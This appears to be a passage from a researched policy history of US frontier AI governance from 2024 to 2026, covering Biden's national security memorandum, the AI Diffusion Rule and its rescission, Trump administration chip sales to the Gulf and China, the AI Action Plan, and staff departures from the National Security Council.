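Biden wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to adopt the new AI models much faster than they usually adopted technology. He gave them 30 days to set up a working group on buying AI, told them to revise their hiring rules, and required each agency to have a chief AI officer. A companion framework listed forbidden uses, such as removing humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons. On a White House call with reporters the day before, an official argued that such bans would speed adoption, because staff who don't know what the law allows tend not to experiment.

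The memorandum also treated American AI companies as targets for foreign spies. The NSC staff and the director of national intelligence's office had 90 days to recommend how the agencies should watch for threats to AI developers and chipmakers. Biden's lawyers coined the term "critical technical artifacts" for information, including model weights, that would make a model much cheaper to recreate or use. The committee that reviews foreign investments was to consider whether a deal would give a foreign buyer access to such material. Biden also made attracting foreign AI specialists a national security priority. Engineers who change countries can spread know-how, but he evidently thought America gained more from that movement than it lost.

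The AI Safety Institute was to do most of the testing. It had 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release, checking whether they could help with cyber attacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously without human direction, or automate the building of other models that could do these things. The National Security Agency would run secret tests for cyber risks, and the Department of Energy would do the same for nuclear and radiological risks. Secret tests for biological and chemical risks would come later, partly because officials had to make sure that nobody mistook the tests for weapons research. They had 210 days to produce a roadmap for these tests.

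Companies could refuse the Institute's tests. A reporter on the White House call asked whether the administration wanted to make the companies' promises binding. An official replied that Congress had several proposals before it and that the memorandum dealt with the government's own commitments.

Most of the work also depended on whoever won the election twelve days later. The 90-day deadlines fell on 22 January 2025, two days after Biden left office, and the first annual report to the president on the Institute's tests was due in July. Sullivan said in the summer of 2025 that the Trump administration had not discarded the memorandum.

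### Sullivan at the National War College

Sullivan presented the memorandum the same day to officers at the National War College in Washington. He told them that AI was advancing faster than electrification, nuclear weapons, space flight and the internet had, and that experts disagreed about its future more than he had seen with any other technology. Some expected exponential growth within the decade and others a plateau. He said he could not tell who was right, so he had to prepare for both.

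The third difference was that private companies led the work. The government had paid for much of nuclear physics and space exploration, and so had shaped them from early on, but it had no such influence over frontier AI. This is why much of the memorandum has the government offering companies intelligence about spies, asking them to submit to tests, and buying their products. For chips, however, the government already had the legal power to stop a sale.

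Officials used the nuclear comparison selectively, drawing mostly on the history of how America had stayed ahead. Some told CSIS that early strategy papers on nuclear and space technology had directly inspired the memorandum. CSIS's example is NSC-68, a 1950 paper that recommended a huge military build-up in answer to the Soviet bomb, though CSIS concedes that the parallel is imperfect because Biden was not proposing an arms build-up. The memorandum cites the treaties against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons only as a precedent for its short section on international rules.

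Sullivan's speech had the same emphasis. He warned that America could "have the best team but lose because we didn't put it on the field". He wanted more foreign talent, more research money, and tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of new clean power for data centres. CSIS notes that the country's entire generating capacity was about 1,250 gigawatts. Sullivan denied that preventing misuse conflicted with speed. He said that safety standards had let the early railways run faster trains, and that clear rules would similarly make agencies more willing to use AI.

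The railway argument works for the government's own use of AI, because an officer who trusts a model will use it more. It does not apply to misuse by other people, because a rule that reassures the officer does not stop a gang with its own copy of the model. Keeping the model from the gang might well require a slower release, and Sullivan did not say how much delay he would accept. He named no terrorist or criminal who might use AI, and China was the only rival he discussed at any length.

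### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the same speech, Sullivan announced that a "new global approach to AI diffusion" was coming. The administration needed one because, since October 2023, American companies had needed licences to send advanced chips to most of the Middle East and many other places, and officials had to decide each large application separately. Microsoft's partnership with G42, an Emirati company, had led to an agreement between the American and Emirati governments. According to CSIS, some national security leaders questioned why America would encourage a strategic technology to move abroad at all.

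The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, issued the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the rule required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) counts 18 allies exempt from the restrictions, including Britain, Japan and Canada. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other adversaries could buy none of these chips. About 120 other countries could buy them up to a limit.

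Each middle-tier country was limited to 790 million points of computing power for 2025 to 2027, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). A country whose government promised to protect the chips could have up to twice as much. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800 points on the department's 2022 measure of chip speed, so the basic limit was roughly 50,000 H100s. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, needed no licence and did not count towards the limit.

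Companies could avoid the national limit by passing a security review. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025) describes two kinds of approval. A "universal validated end user" had its headquarters in America or one of the 18 allies and could build data centres in most of the world without seeking permission each time. It had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in America and those allies, and no more than 7 per cent in any one other country. A "national validated end user" could come from a middle-tier country and received its own allowance for each country where it built data centres.

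The rule put Poland in the middle tier, although it belongs to NATO and the European Union. If a Polish company wanted to open a data centre with 60,000 H100s near Warsaw, it would need 948 million points, which alone would exceed Poland's basic limit. The limit would rise to 1,580 million if the Polish government made the promises that Washington wanted, but this one data centre would use 60 per cent of it. The company would do better to apply as a national validated end user. By the White House's estimate, that status would allow it about 320,000 leading chips over two years if it met American security standards.

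An American cloud company could also build the data centre as a universal validated end user. However, 60,000 chips could make up no more than 7 per cent of the company's total, so it would need the equivalent of at least 857,000 H100s worldwide, about 643,000 of them in America and the 18 allies. Very few companies were that large, so the rule suited the biggest American cloud companies, provided they did most of their building at home. Biden made building at home easier on 14 January, when he ordered the defence and energy departments to find federal land for AI data centres.

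The example also shows that the officials were trying to limit how well a middle-tier country could keep up with the frontier. At 40 per cent efficiency, the 60,000 chips near Warsaw would take about seven weeks to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold at which Biden's 2023 order required reports. A buyer with 1,700 chips would need nearly five years. A single company that owned Poland's entire basic allowance of 50,000 chips could do it in two months, so the limit did not prevent a middle-tier country from training a model of that size. But developers were using several times more computing power each year, so a fixed allowance would have left such a country further behind with each generation of models.

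### The first control on model weights

The department used the same threshold for a licence requirement on model weights, which no government had tried before. It covered closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, if training had taken 10^26 operations or more. Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI and Controls on Advanced Computing* reports that officials would presume approval for exports to the 18 allies and refusal for exports elsewhere. The control could also apply to models trained abroad on American chips. Cloud companies were warned to be careful when helping to train a covered model for a customer with a foreign parent.

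The rule exempted weights that anyone could download, in line with a federal report of July 2024 that had advised against restricting them for the time being. The exemption made little difference in January 2025, because the largest open model from an American company, Meta's Llama 3.1, had taken only about 4 × 10^25 operations to train, which was below the rule's threshold. The rule also didn't restrict paid access to closed models over the internet, so criminals could still use them that way. It therefore applied only to deliberate transfers of closed weights and, through the security conditions on data centres, to theft.

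### The premises and the objections

Officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that models would probably keep improving as developers used more computing power, and that better models would help malicious people do more harm. They cited the annual threat assessment of February 2024, in which the intelligence agencies expected AI to assist military operations, cyber attacks and mass surveillance, and to help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. They also cited a report in which Homeland Security expected such weapons to become easier for both states and non-state groups to build. They weighed these risks against the benefits for health, education and food supply that they expected from "validated entities operating under secure conditions". For the limits to work, countries also had to have no good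 substitute for American chips, and computing power had to be a fair measure of danger.

This case for the controls was broader than the one of October 2022, when the department had spoken mainly about the Chinese state, but the controls themselves did not fully match it. They sorted buyers by country and headquarters, which helps against a government that wants 100,000 chips but does little against a small group that wants instructions for making nerve gas. Terrorists would benefit from the spread of a finished model, which only the part of the rule on model weights addressed.

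Computing power was already an uncertain measure of danger. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek had published a model that performed about as well as leading American models from earlier that year. By the company's figures, training it took around 3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold.

Chip and cloud companies criticised the rule before officials had finished it. Oracle executive vice president Ken Glueck predicted that it would push much of the world towards Chinese technology. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's head of government affairs, called it a "regulatory morass" that officials had drafted in secret. The chip industry's trade association complained that the administration was rushing out a major change days before a new president took over. In February 2025 Microsoft president Brad Smith urged Trump's officials to remove the limits on middle-tier countries because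 he thought those countries would otherwise look elsewhere for their AI.

Allies left out of the 18 favoured countries objected to their lower ranking. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18, so the rule divided a single market in which goods are supposed to move freely. Two European commissioners said in a joint statement that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland's government also protested, and it is hard to see why the United States considered Poland a greater risk than Spain, which was among the 18.

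Officials had answers to some of these criticisms. Sullivan had said in October that the policy came out of a year of conversations with allies, industry and partners. This contradicts the charge of secrecy, though hearing a company's views is different from showing it a draft. The department gave companies until 15 May to comment and did not require them to comply before then. The public record shows 67 comments (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said in a statement quoted in Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that the aim was to keep the best technology from adversaries while sharing the benefits with partners. Anthropic supported the rule, which would have held back its Chinese competitors. It wanted a lower limit on the size of orders exempt from licensing, because smugglers could split a large purchase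 into small ones.

The argument about Chinese substitutes was the most serious, and Sullivan had partly accepted it. He told the War College that America had to make countries a better offer before they went "too far down an untrusted road". Defenders of the rule replied that China could not yet make enough advanced chips for itself, let alone for export. That was true in January 2025, and it gave the policy a few years to work, but the worry remained that a country once told to wait would begin planning to do without America.

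The Biden administration imposed these costs on Nvidia, then among the most valuable companies in the world, without a sudden event forcing it to act, which suggests that business interests did not decide policy. Still, Biden's officials issued the rule in their last week, when they had little left to lose, and delayed compliance until their successors would have to enforce it. Gibson Dunn told clients in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) that the concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate Trump's officials. In May 2025, however, the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

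### What Sullivan said on the way out

On the day the rule came out, a reporter asked Sullivan to name the greatest threat facing the next administration. He said China or Russia would be the easy answers, then talked about how quickly AI would transform the world. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025), he urged Trump's team not to make AI a partisan issue. He also said his colleagues had informed the incoming team of their last AI measures but had not coordinated with it.

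He was more forthcoming in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, three days before he left office. He said that if America handled AI badly, the results could include "the democratization of extremely powerful and lethal weapons", mass unemployment and a flood of misinformation. His October speech had not plainly stated the fear that such weapons could spread to anyone. He added that he was no "doomer", and that the government would need a new kind of relationship with companies that held so much power.

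The Axios reporters also wrote, based on private conversations, that Biden's senior staff had calculated every move to keep China from winning and had basically said that nothing else mattered. This paraphrases unnamed people, and officials often talk more bluntly in private than they act. But the reporters' account fits the rule's design better than the official warnings about amateurs with chemical weapons do.

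Sullivan's account of a conversation with Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who was advising Trump's transition, shows that he considered the drawbacks of restriction. Andreessen had told The Free Press that his discussions with the Biden administration were "absolutely horrifying" and that he feared the administration would keep AI in the hands of a few large companies. Sullivan remembered a calmer exchange. He told Axios that Andreessen had argued that a national security adviser, whose job is to think about "downside risk", should also consider how much better it was for the world's AI applications to run on "American rails" than on another country's. Sullivan called this "a very fair point".

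According to Sullivan, the benefit Andreessen had in mind was influence, not cures for diseases or economic growth, so Sullivan could agree with him while thinking only about security. Sullivan had himself told the War College that he wanted America to be "the technology partner of choice" around the world. He did not say when he and Andreessen had spoken, and there is no way to tell whether the conversation affected the rule.

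### What they believed, and what they left undone

In mid-2025 Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that he had planned on the assumption that transformative AI was "distinctly possible" within a couple of years, though he did not think it certain even by 2030. Ben Buchanan, who had coordinated much of the White House's work on AI, was more confident. He told Ezra Klein of *The New York Times* in March 2025 that extraordinarily capable systems would quite likely arrive during Trump's term. Buchanan also compared AI to the space race, recalling John F. Kennedy's argument that America had to lead in space to help decide whether it would be peaceful. On this view, America had to lead in AI before it tried to set rules, so an official who expected powerful AI soon had more reason to hurry.

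Both men left work unfinished. When Klein pressed Buchanan on what the government had planned for people who lost their jobs to AI, Buchanan had no detailed plan to offer. Sullivan regretted that the government had been slow to adopt AI. He worked on AI policy every day as national security adviser, but admitted that he used AI tools much less in that job than he did afterwards. He also worried that China's army was in a better position to adopt them than the Pentagon.

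He still supported selling chips to the Gulf states, as long as the buyers met high security standards and America limited the number of chips. He did not want America to depend on the Middle East for computing power as it once had for oil, and he wanted the largest training runs to take place there, not abroad. The 75 and 7 per cent limits had served the same purposes.

He was less sure about legislation. He thought it was too early to write detailed rules for a technology whose course nobody could predict, and that the government should prepare tools it could use when necessary. He expected Congress to act only after something had gone wrong in the real world, as it had when it passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He did not think warnings or demonstrations would be enough. Congress had not passed a law on frontier models by the time Biden left office.

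## 2025: the Trump administration and the case for spreading American AI

Biden had governed frontier AI almost entirely through presidential orders and export rules, so his successor could undo the policy without Congress. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's measures, according to the notes to the federal code on Counsel Stack. Companies no longer had to tell the government about their largest training runs or the results of their safety tests.

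Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), followed three days later. In it, Trump told agencies to review their actions under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind those that conflicted with his new policy or might obstruct it. Commentators often credit this order with revoking Biden's, which Trump had already revoked. The new policy was to sustain "America's global AI dominance", and Trump gave three advisers 180 days to write an action plan: Michael Kratsios, his science adviser; David Sacks, a venture capitalist he had made special adviser for AI and crypto; and the national security adviser. The order names national security as one purpose of dominance and does not mention weapons, theft or misuse. However, Trump left the chip controls in force, along with Biden's memorandum on AI and national security.

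### A Chinese model in the first week

On inauguration day the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that worked through problems step by step and performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public model. A week later American shares lost more than $1 trillion in value. Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, wrote that the administration seemed as surprised as investors were.

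R1 was sudden, public and expensive, so it met nearly all of Birkland's criteria for a focusing event. Officials agreed that it mattered but drew different lessons from it. Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry but also welcomed China's progress, according to Nolan's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (2025). His press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that the National Security Council was reviewing the implications, according to OODA Loop's *White House evaluates effect of China AI app DeepSeek on national security*. Sacks claimed that R1 proved Trump right to scrap Biden's safety rules, because they had held American companies back while China imposed nothing similar. Meyer pointed out that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations.

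Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, told senators on 29 January that DeepSeek had found ways around the export controls on Nvidia's chips. He said China could compete, but it had to "stop using our tools to compete with us" (Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn’t ‘Above Board’* (2025)). Two senators from opposite parties, Warren and Hawley, wrote to him that DeepSeek was "an export control failure". They blamed the Commerce Department for bowing to lobbyists and closing a loophole too late. The loophole had allowed Nvidia to make the A800 and then the H800, a similar version of its next chip, which Chinese companies could buy legally until October 2023.

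People therefore used the same shock to argue for looser rules at home and tighter ones abroad. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, took a calmer view. He told Meyer that the chip controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10 to 15 per cent and might need another year or two to have much effect, so all anyone could do was wait.

### Vance in Paris

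Vice President JD Vance made the domestic part of the argument on 11 February at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley meeting. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity because the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times (2025)). He also suggested that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, a government should consider whether the public or the company would benefit. More than 60 countries signed a joint statement, but the United States did not, according to the Associated Press (2025).

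Two passages in the speech don't fit its reputation. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), an approving opinion piece, quotes Vance's caveat that not all concerns about safety "go out the window". In the transcript that accompanies Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance complains that authoritarian regimes have stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies and surveillance, and he promises to block them "full stop". That is a promise to stop proliferation, though he was concerned with governments and wanted to protect American technology.

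### The Diffusion Rule goes, and the Gulf gets chips

On 13 May, two days before companies would have had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind Biden's AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have burdened companies and had offended dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, promised to share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. The law firm Steptoe noted in *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* that the licence requirement on model weights disappeared along with the chip quotas. The bureau said it would issue a replacement, but none had appeared by January 2026.

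The bureau issued three pieces of guidance the same day. One explained how American companies could spot buyers who planned to pass chips on. Another warned companies about letting Chinese models train or run on American chips. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains that this warning relied on existing catch-all controls, which apply when a seller knows of a forbidden use. The third concerned Huawei's Ascend chips. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) summarises a version in which using an Ascend chip anywhere in the world broke American law. The bureau soon updated its press release, as Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) records, and the release on its website now mentions only the "risks" of using the chips.

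Trump was in Riyadh that day, and Humain, a new Saudi state company, announced that it would buy 18,000 of Nvidia's latest chips and several hundred thousand over five years. In Abu Dhabi two days later, Trump and the Emirati president unveiled plans for a data centre campus that would eventually draw five gigawatts. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement under which the Emirates could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies building there. Biden's rule would have given a country in the middle tier the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s over three years, whereas G42's share alone could reach 100,000 newer chips a year. The American companies' share departed less from Biden's policy, because his officials had also been willing to let approved cloud companies build in the Gulf.

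John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, worried that the chips or their computing power would end up serving Chinese firms. Sacks answered that the chips came in two-ton racks eight feet tall, which nobody could smuggle out in a briefcase, and that an inspector could visit the data centre and count them. Such inspections would help against smuggling but wouldn't stop a Chinese company from renting the chips over the internet. The department moved more slowly than the announcements had suggested. In November it approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each for G42 and Humain, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

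### The Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump had ordered in January, came out on 23 July. Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser, signed it. Its first sentence describes a race for global dominance. Most of its recommendations concern deregulation, data centres, electricity and the adoption of AI, and they include support for open-weight models. The three men also wanted to sell the "full AI technology stack", from chips to applications, to every country willing to join an American alliance. Refusing to sell, they wrote, would be an "unforced error" that sent those countries to China. Trump signed an order on AI exports the same day, one of three orders listed in AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan*.

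The vocabulary had changed too. Rubio and his colleagues wrote that the "diffusion of American technology" would keep allies from depending on an adversary. They used "proliferation" once, in a passage about responding to technical failures, where it meant only that more organisations were using AI.

The administration still worried about misuse. It said that preventing theft and misuse by "malicious actors" was one of three principles that ran through the whole plan, and it was stricter than Biden on biology. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic code can order pieces of synthetic DNA by post. The plan would require every institution with federal research money to use suppliers that screen both the sequence and the customer. It calls for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", as Biden's framework had done. It also proposes that suppliers share data, so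 that a customer rejected by one cannot simply go to another. The follow-through was weaker, as Trump's science office missed the 90-day deadline he had set in May for revising the existing screening framework.

On chips, the three advisers wanted to close gaps that Biden had left. American and allied rules covered the large machines that make chips but left out many of their components, and the plan called for controls on those parts too. Allies that replaced blocked American sales with their own could face tariffs. Officials would also "explore" using location checks built into AI chips to confirm that none had reached a forbidden country. Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a bill in May to make such checks compulsory. The checks were meant to stop smuggling, but they also threatened the sales that other parts of the plan were meant to promote. A week after the plan appeared, China's internet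 regulator summoned Nvidia to ask whether its chips contained tracking devices or back doors, and Nvidia said that they did not and should not.

The AI Action Plan comes closest to Biden's concerns in its passage on frontier models. It said that the most powerful systems might soon pose new risks in cyber attacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, would test for these risks in partnership with developers. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, singled this section out for praise but added that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. The plan gave a new reason for testing, which was that because America led, its models were "likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". On this reasoning, the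 tests would give early warning of what adversaries will have, and nobody proposed holding back a model that failed them.

CAISI's second job was to look for back doors, censorship and Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese models. The plan treats loss of control as a question of reliability. It acknowledges, in a passage reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), that engineers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. It calls for the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to lead a programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, because unpredictable models are hard to use in defence.

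### H20 and H200: selling to China

Trump's officials at first tightened the controls on chip exports to China. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fall within the October 2023 limits. The company took a charge of about $4.5 billion on stock it could no longer sell.

In July they reversed the decision. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied Trump in person, and *The New York Times* reported that Sacks had helped make the case. Lutnick told CNBC that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that America should sell China enough to keep its developers addicted to American technology. Six months earlier he had wanted China to stop using American tools. He also linked the sales to a trade settlement in which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give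 the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales.

Twenty security specialists and former officials, including Matt Pottinger from Trump's first administration, wrote to Lutnick that the July decision was a strategic mistake. They argued that the H20's fast memory mattered more than its slow processor. Running a finished model for many users, known as inference, depends heavily on how quickly a chip reads its memory. The H20 reads about 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with about 3,350 for the H100, which China still could not buy.

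On 8 December Trump went much further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*). The US government would take 25 per cent of the sales (Loveless, *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*). The H200 has the H100's processor with more and faster memory. It scores about 15,800 points on the department's scale against the H20's 2,400, which makes it six to seven times as powerful.

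The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse sales to China of chips like the H200. They would now decide case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not. The exporter must certify that the sale will not make American customers wait longer, and that China will receive no more than half as many of the chips as American customers have. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States must check a sample from each batch.

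The half-share limit is generous. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send 500,000 to China, with ten times the computing power that Biden's rule would have given Poland as its basic three-year allowance. Oddly, a Chinese company may get case-by-case review for a data centre in Shanghai, but officials still presume refusal if it wants the same chips for one in Malaysia. The chips must also be shipped from the United States. Since most come from Taiwan, they have to be imported first, which lets Washington tax them on entry and avoid the constitutional ban on taxing exports. The tariff was introduced alongside the rule and used the same performance thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

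The bureau's officials wrote that they wanted to ensure China's computing capabilities did not "exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". They were content with a lead of about one generation in the chips themselves, which is close to the sliding-scale approach Sullivan abandoned in 2022.

### The argument for spreading American AI, and its critics

Sacks and his allies made their case in interviews, posts and podcasts, and much of it rested on the claim that AI capabilities will spread whatever Washington does. R1 was their best evidence. In January Sacks put the American lead at three to six months, and in August he argued that the leading models were clustering around similar performance, with no company pulling away. On that reasoning, if a rival will have a capability within months anyway, a control that shuts American companies out of a market hardly seems worthwhile.

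China hawks replied that R1 had not spread without help. DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia chips. In January 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), the Chinese Communist Party committee chaired by Moolenaar, wrote to Lutnick that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical support as an ordinary customer, before evidence emerged of DeepSeek's links with the Chinese military. Other members of Congress argued in a letter from the Office of Rep. Gabe Amo (2026) that China could not yet make the chips its AI industry needed, partly because of years of export controls. Sacks had told Fox News that if American companies took steps to prevent distillation, it "would definitely slow down some of these copycat models" (The Nightly's *Trump’s crypto tsar says IP theft possible in DeepSeek’s shock rise*). If distillation can be slowed, how fast AI spreads depends partly on policy. The Action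 Plan's own case for testing relies on a delay of a few months, because a preview is useful only if there is time to act on it. This weakens the reply Sacks's side could still make, that a few months do not matter much.

A second claim was that the country whose technology the world uses will set the terms. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, said that success should be measured by market share. Sacks often said that America would have won if most of the world ran on American chips and models in five years, and lost if it ran on Huawei's. Software written for Nvidia's chips is costly to move to other chips, so an early sale can keep a customer for years. Sullivan had conceded much of this when he called Marc Andreessen's remark about "American rails" a fair point.

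The shortage of advanced AI chips China could export weakened the argument about market share. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 of these chips that year and would sell most of them inside China. He warned against taking comfort from this, since China was catching up quickly. A Gulf ruler choosing a supplier for the next decade will consider more than current output, so the argument is reasonable for such countries.

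The case for spreading American AI is much weaker for China itself. Kessler said that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security), but Chinese companies run Chinese models on American chips, and Washington cannot recall a chip once it has been delivered. Among former officials, Sullivan objected that China's main problem was a lack of computing power and that Trump was solving it for them. Within days of Trump's announcement in December, Sacks was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). If he was right, the sales would do less harm than the hawks feared, but they would also do little to make China dependent on American technology, because a government set on building up Huawei would avoid relying on American chips.

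The complaint that safety rules slow American firms had the least evidence behind it. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), Trump called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry". Yet Biden's order had asked a handful of companies for reports and required no licences, and investment in AI rose steeply while it was in force. The Action Plan more carefully stated that the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". Its better argument concerned state legislatures, which were considering hundreds of AI bills. A small company could well struggle to follow dozens of different laws, which is a reason to have one national rule but does not settle what that rule should require.

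Finally, Sacks and Vance distrusted the people giving the warnings. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to capture its regulators. Anthropic does have an interest in keeping chips from Chinese competitors, but Nvidia had at least as large an interest in selling them, and Sacks did not treat that as a reason to discount Huang's advice. The evidence behind the warnings was mixed. In May Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon, and OpenAI took a similar precaution in July. Neither company had shown that a novice could do this with a model's help, so a sceptic could fairly call the danger unproven. The Chinese spying campaign that used Claude, which Anthropic disclosed in November, was harder to dismiss as hypothetical.

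### Denied, ranked lower or redefined

The administration kept Blackwell chips from China and demanded DNA screening, which its officials would have had no reason to do if they thought proliferation was imaginary. Sacks also signed a plan that included a forecast of new weapons risks from frontier models "in the near future", three months before he accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. But declarations are weak evidence of an administration's priorities, as Nixon's treatment of the nuclear treaty showed, and what an administration will give up for an aim is better evidence.

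By that standard, Trump's officials ranked misuse by criminals and amateurs low. Their written policy kept the right measures, but they missed a deadline on DNA screening, and their tests of frontier models imposed no obligations on developers. They did impose a serious cost on Nvidia over China for three months in 2025, but withdrew it once Huang had argued against it and China had something to offer in return.

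Biden officials had feared that China would obtain American computing power. Sacks and Lutnick came to fear instead that China would stop needing it and would sell its own to everyone else. On their view, a shipment of H200s to Shanghai is a defence against Huawei, whereas on the earlier view it is proliferation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the earlier view in its strongest form at Davos in January 2026, when he compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

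Loss of control was the risk the administration came closest to denying. In August, Sacks wrote that the leading models were clustering together. He presented this as good news because the "doomers" had predicted that one system would improve itself and leave the others behind, and that had not happened. For someone worried about proliferation, the same clustering means that several other companies, some of them in China, will soon have models that can do whatever the best model can do.

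## January 2025 to March 2026: who advised on AI risk and who left

Sacks was influential in 2025 partly because few other people near the president worked on AI. Under Biden, officials could pass warnings about proliferation up through the NSC's technology staff, the White House science office, the Commerce Department or the intelligence and cyber agencies. Nearly all of these lost experienced people in the fourteen months after Trump's inauguration. Several former officials blame those losses for the change in policy, but there is stronger evidence that the losses affected how well the government carried out its decisions than that they affected what it decided.

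### The National Security Council

In *The Purge*, Curlee (2026) counts 186 policy staff at the NSC when Biden left office and fewer than 50 by June 2025. She was acting head of the NSC's intelligence directorate when Trump took office, and the White House dismissed her in April 2025, so she has a grievance, but press reports match her account of the main events. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports a cut from 350 staff to about half that number, which presumably includes administrative employees.

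The largest dismissal came on 22 January 2025, when the White House told 160 career officials on loan to the National Security Council (NSC) from other departments to clear their desks. In 2017 Trump had kept about 50 of Obama's NSC staff for continuity. By coincidence, the same day was Biden's deadline for recommendations on protecting AI developers from foreign spies, which the NSC staff were supposed to help write. It is not publicly known what happened to those recommendations.

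In early April Laura Loomer, a far-right activist, met Trump in the Oval Office and gave him a list of officials she considered disloyal. The White House then fired David Feith, the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, and at least two other senior staff, according to people who spoke anonymously to Fortune (2025). Trump had appointed Feith months earlier. On 1 May Trump removed Michael Waltz, the national security adviser, and gave the job to Marco Rubio, who remained secretary of state. Dozens more staff had to leave on 23 May. One of them told NPR's *Trump shrinks National Security Council in major foreign policy shakeup* (2025) that they learned at 4:30 pm that they had to be out by 5 pm.

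The administration later closed Feith's whole directorate and replaced it with a supply-chain security team, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). Under Biden, Tarun Chhabra had used that directorate to unite the departments behind the chip controls. An unnamed former official compared the new situation to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists". In July the State Department also closed its office for critical and emerging technology, which had helped coordinate chip and AI policy.

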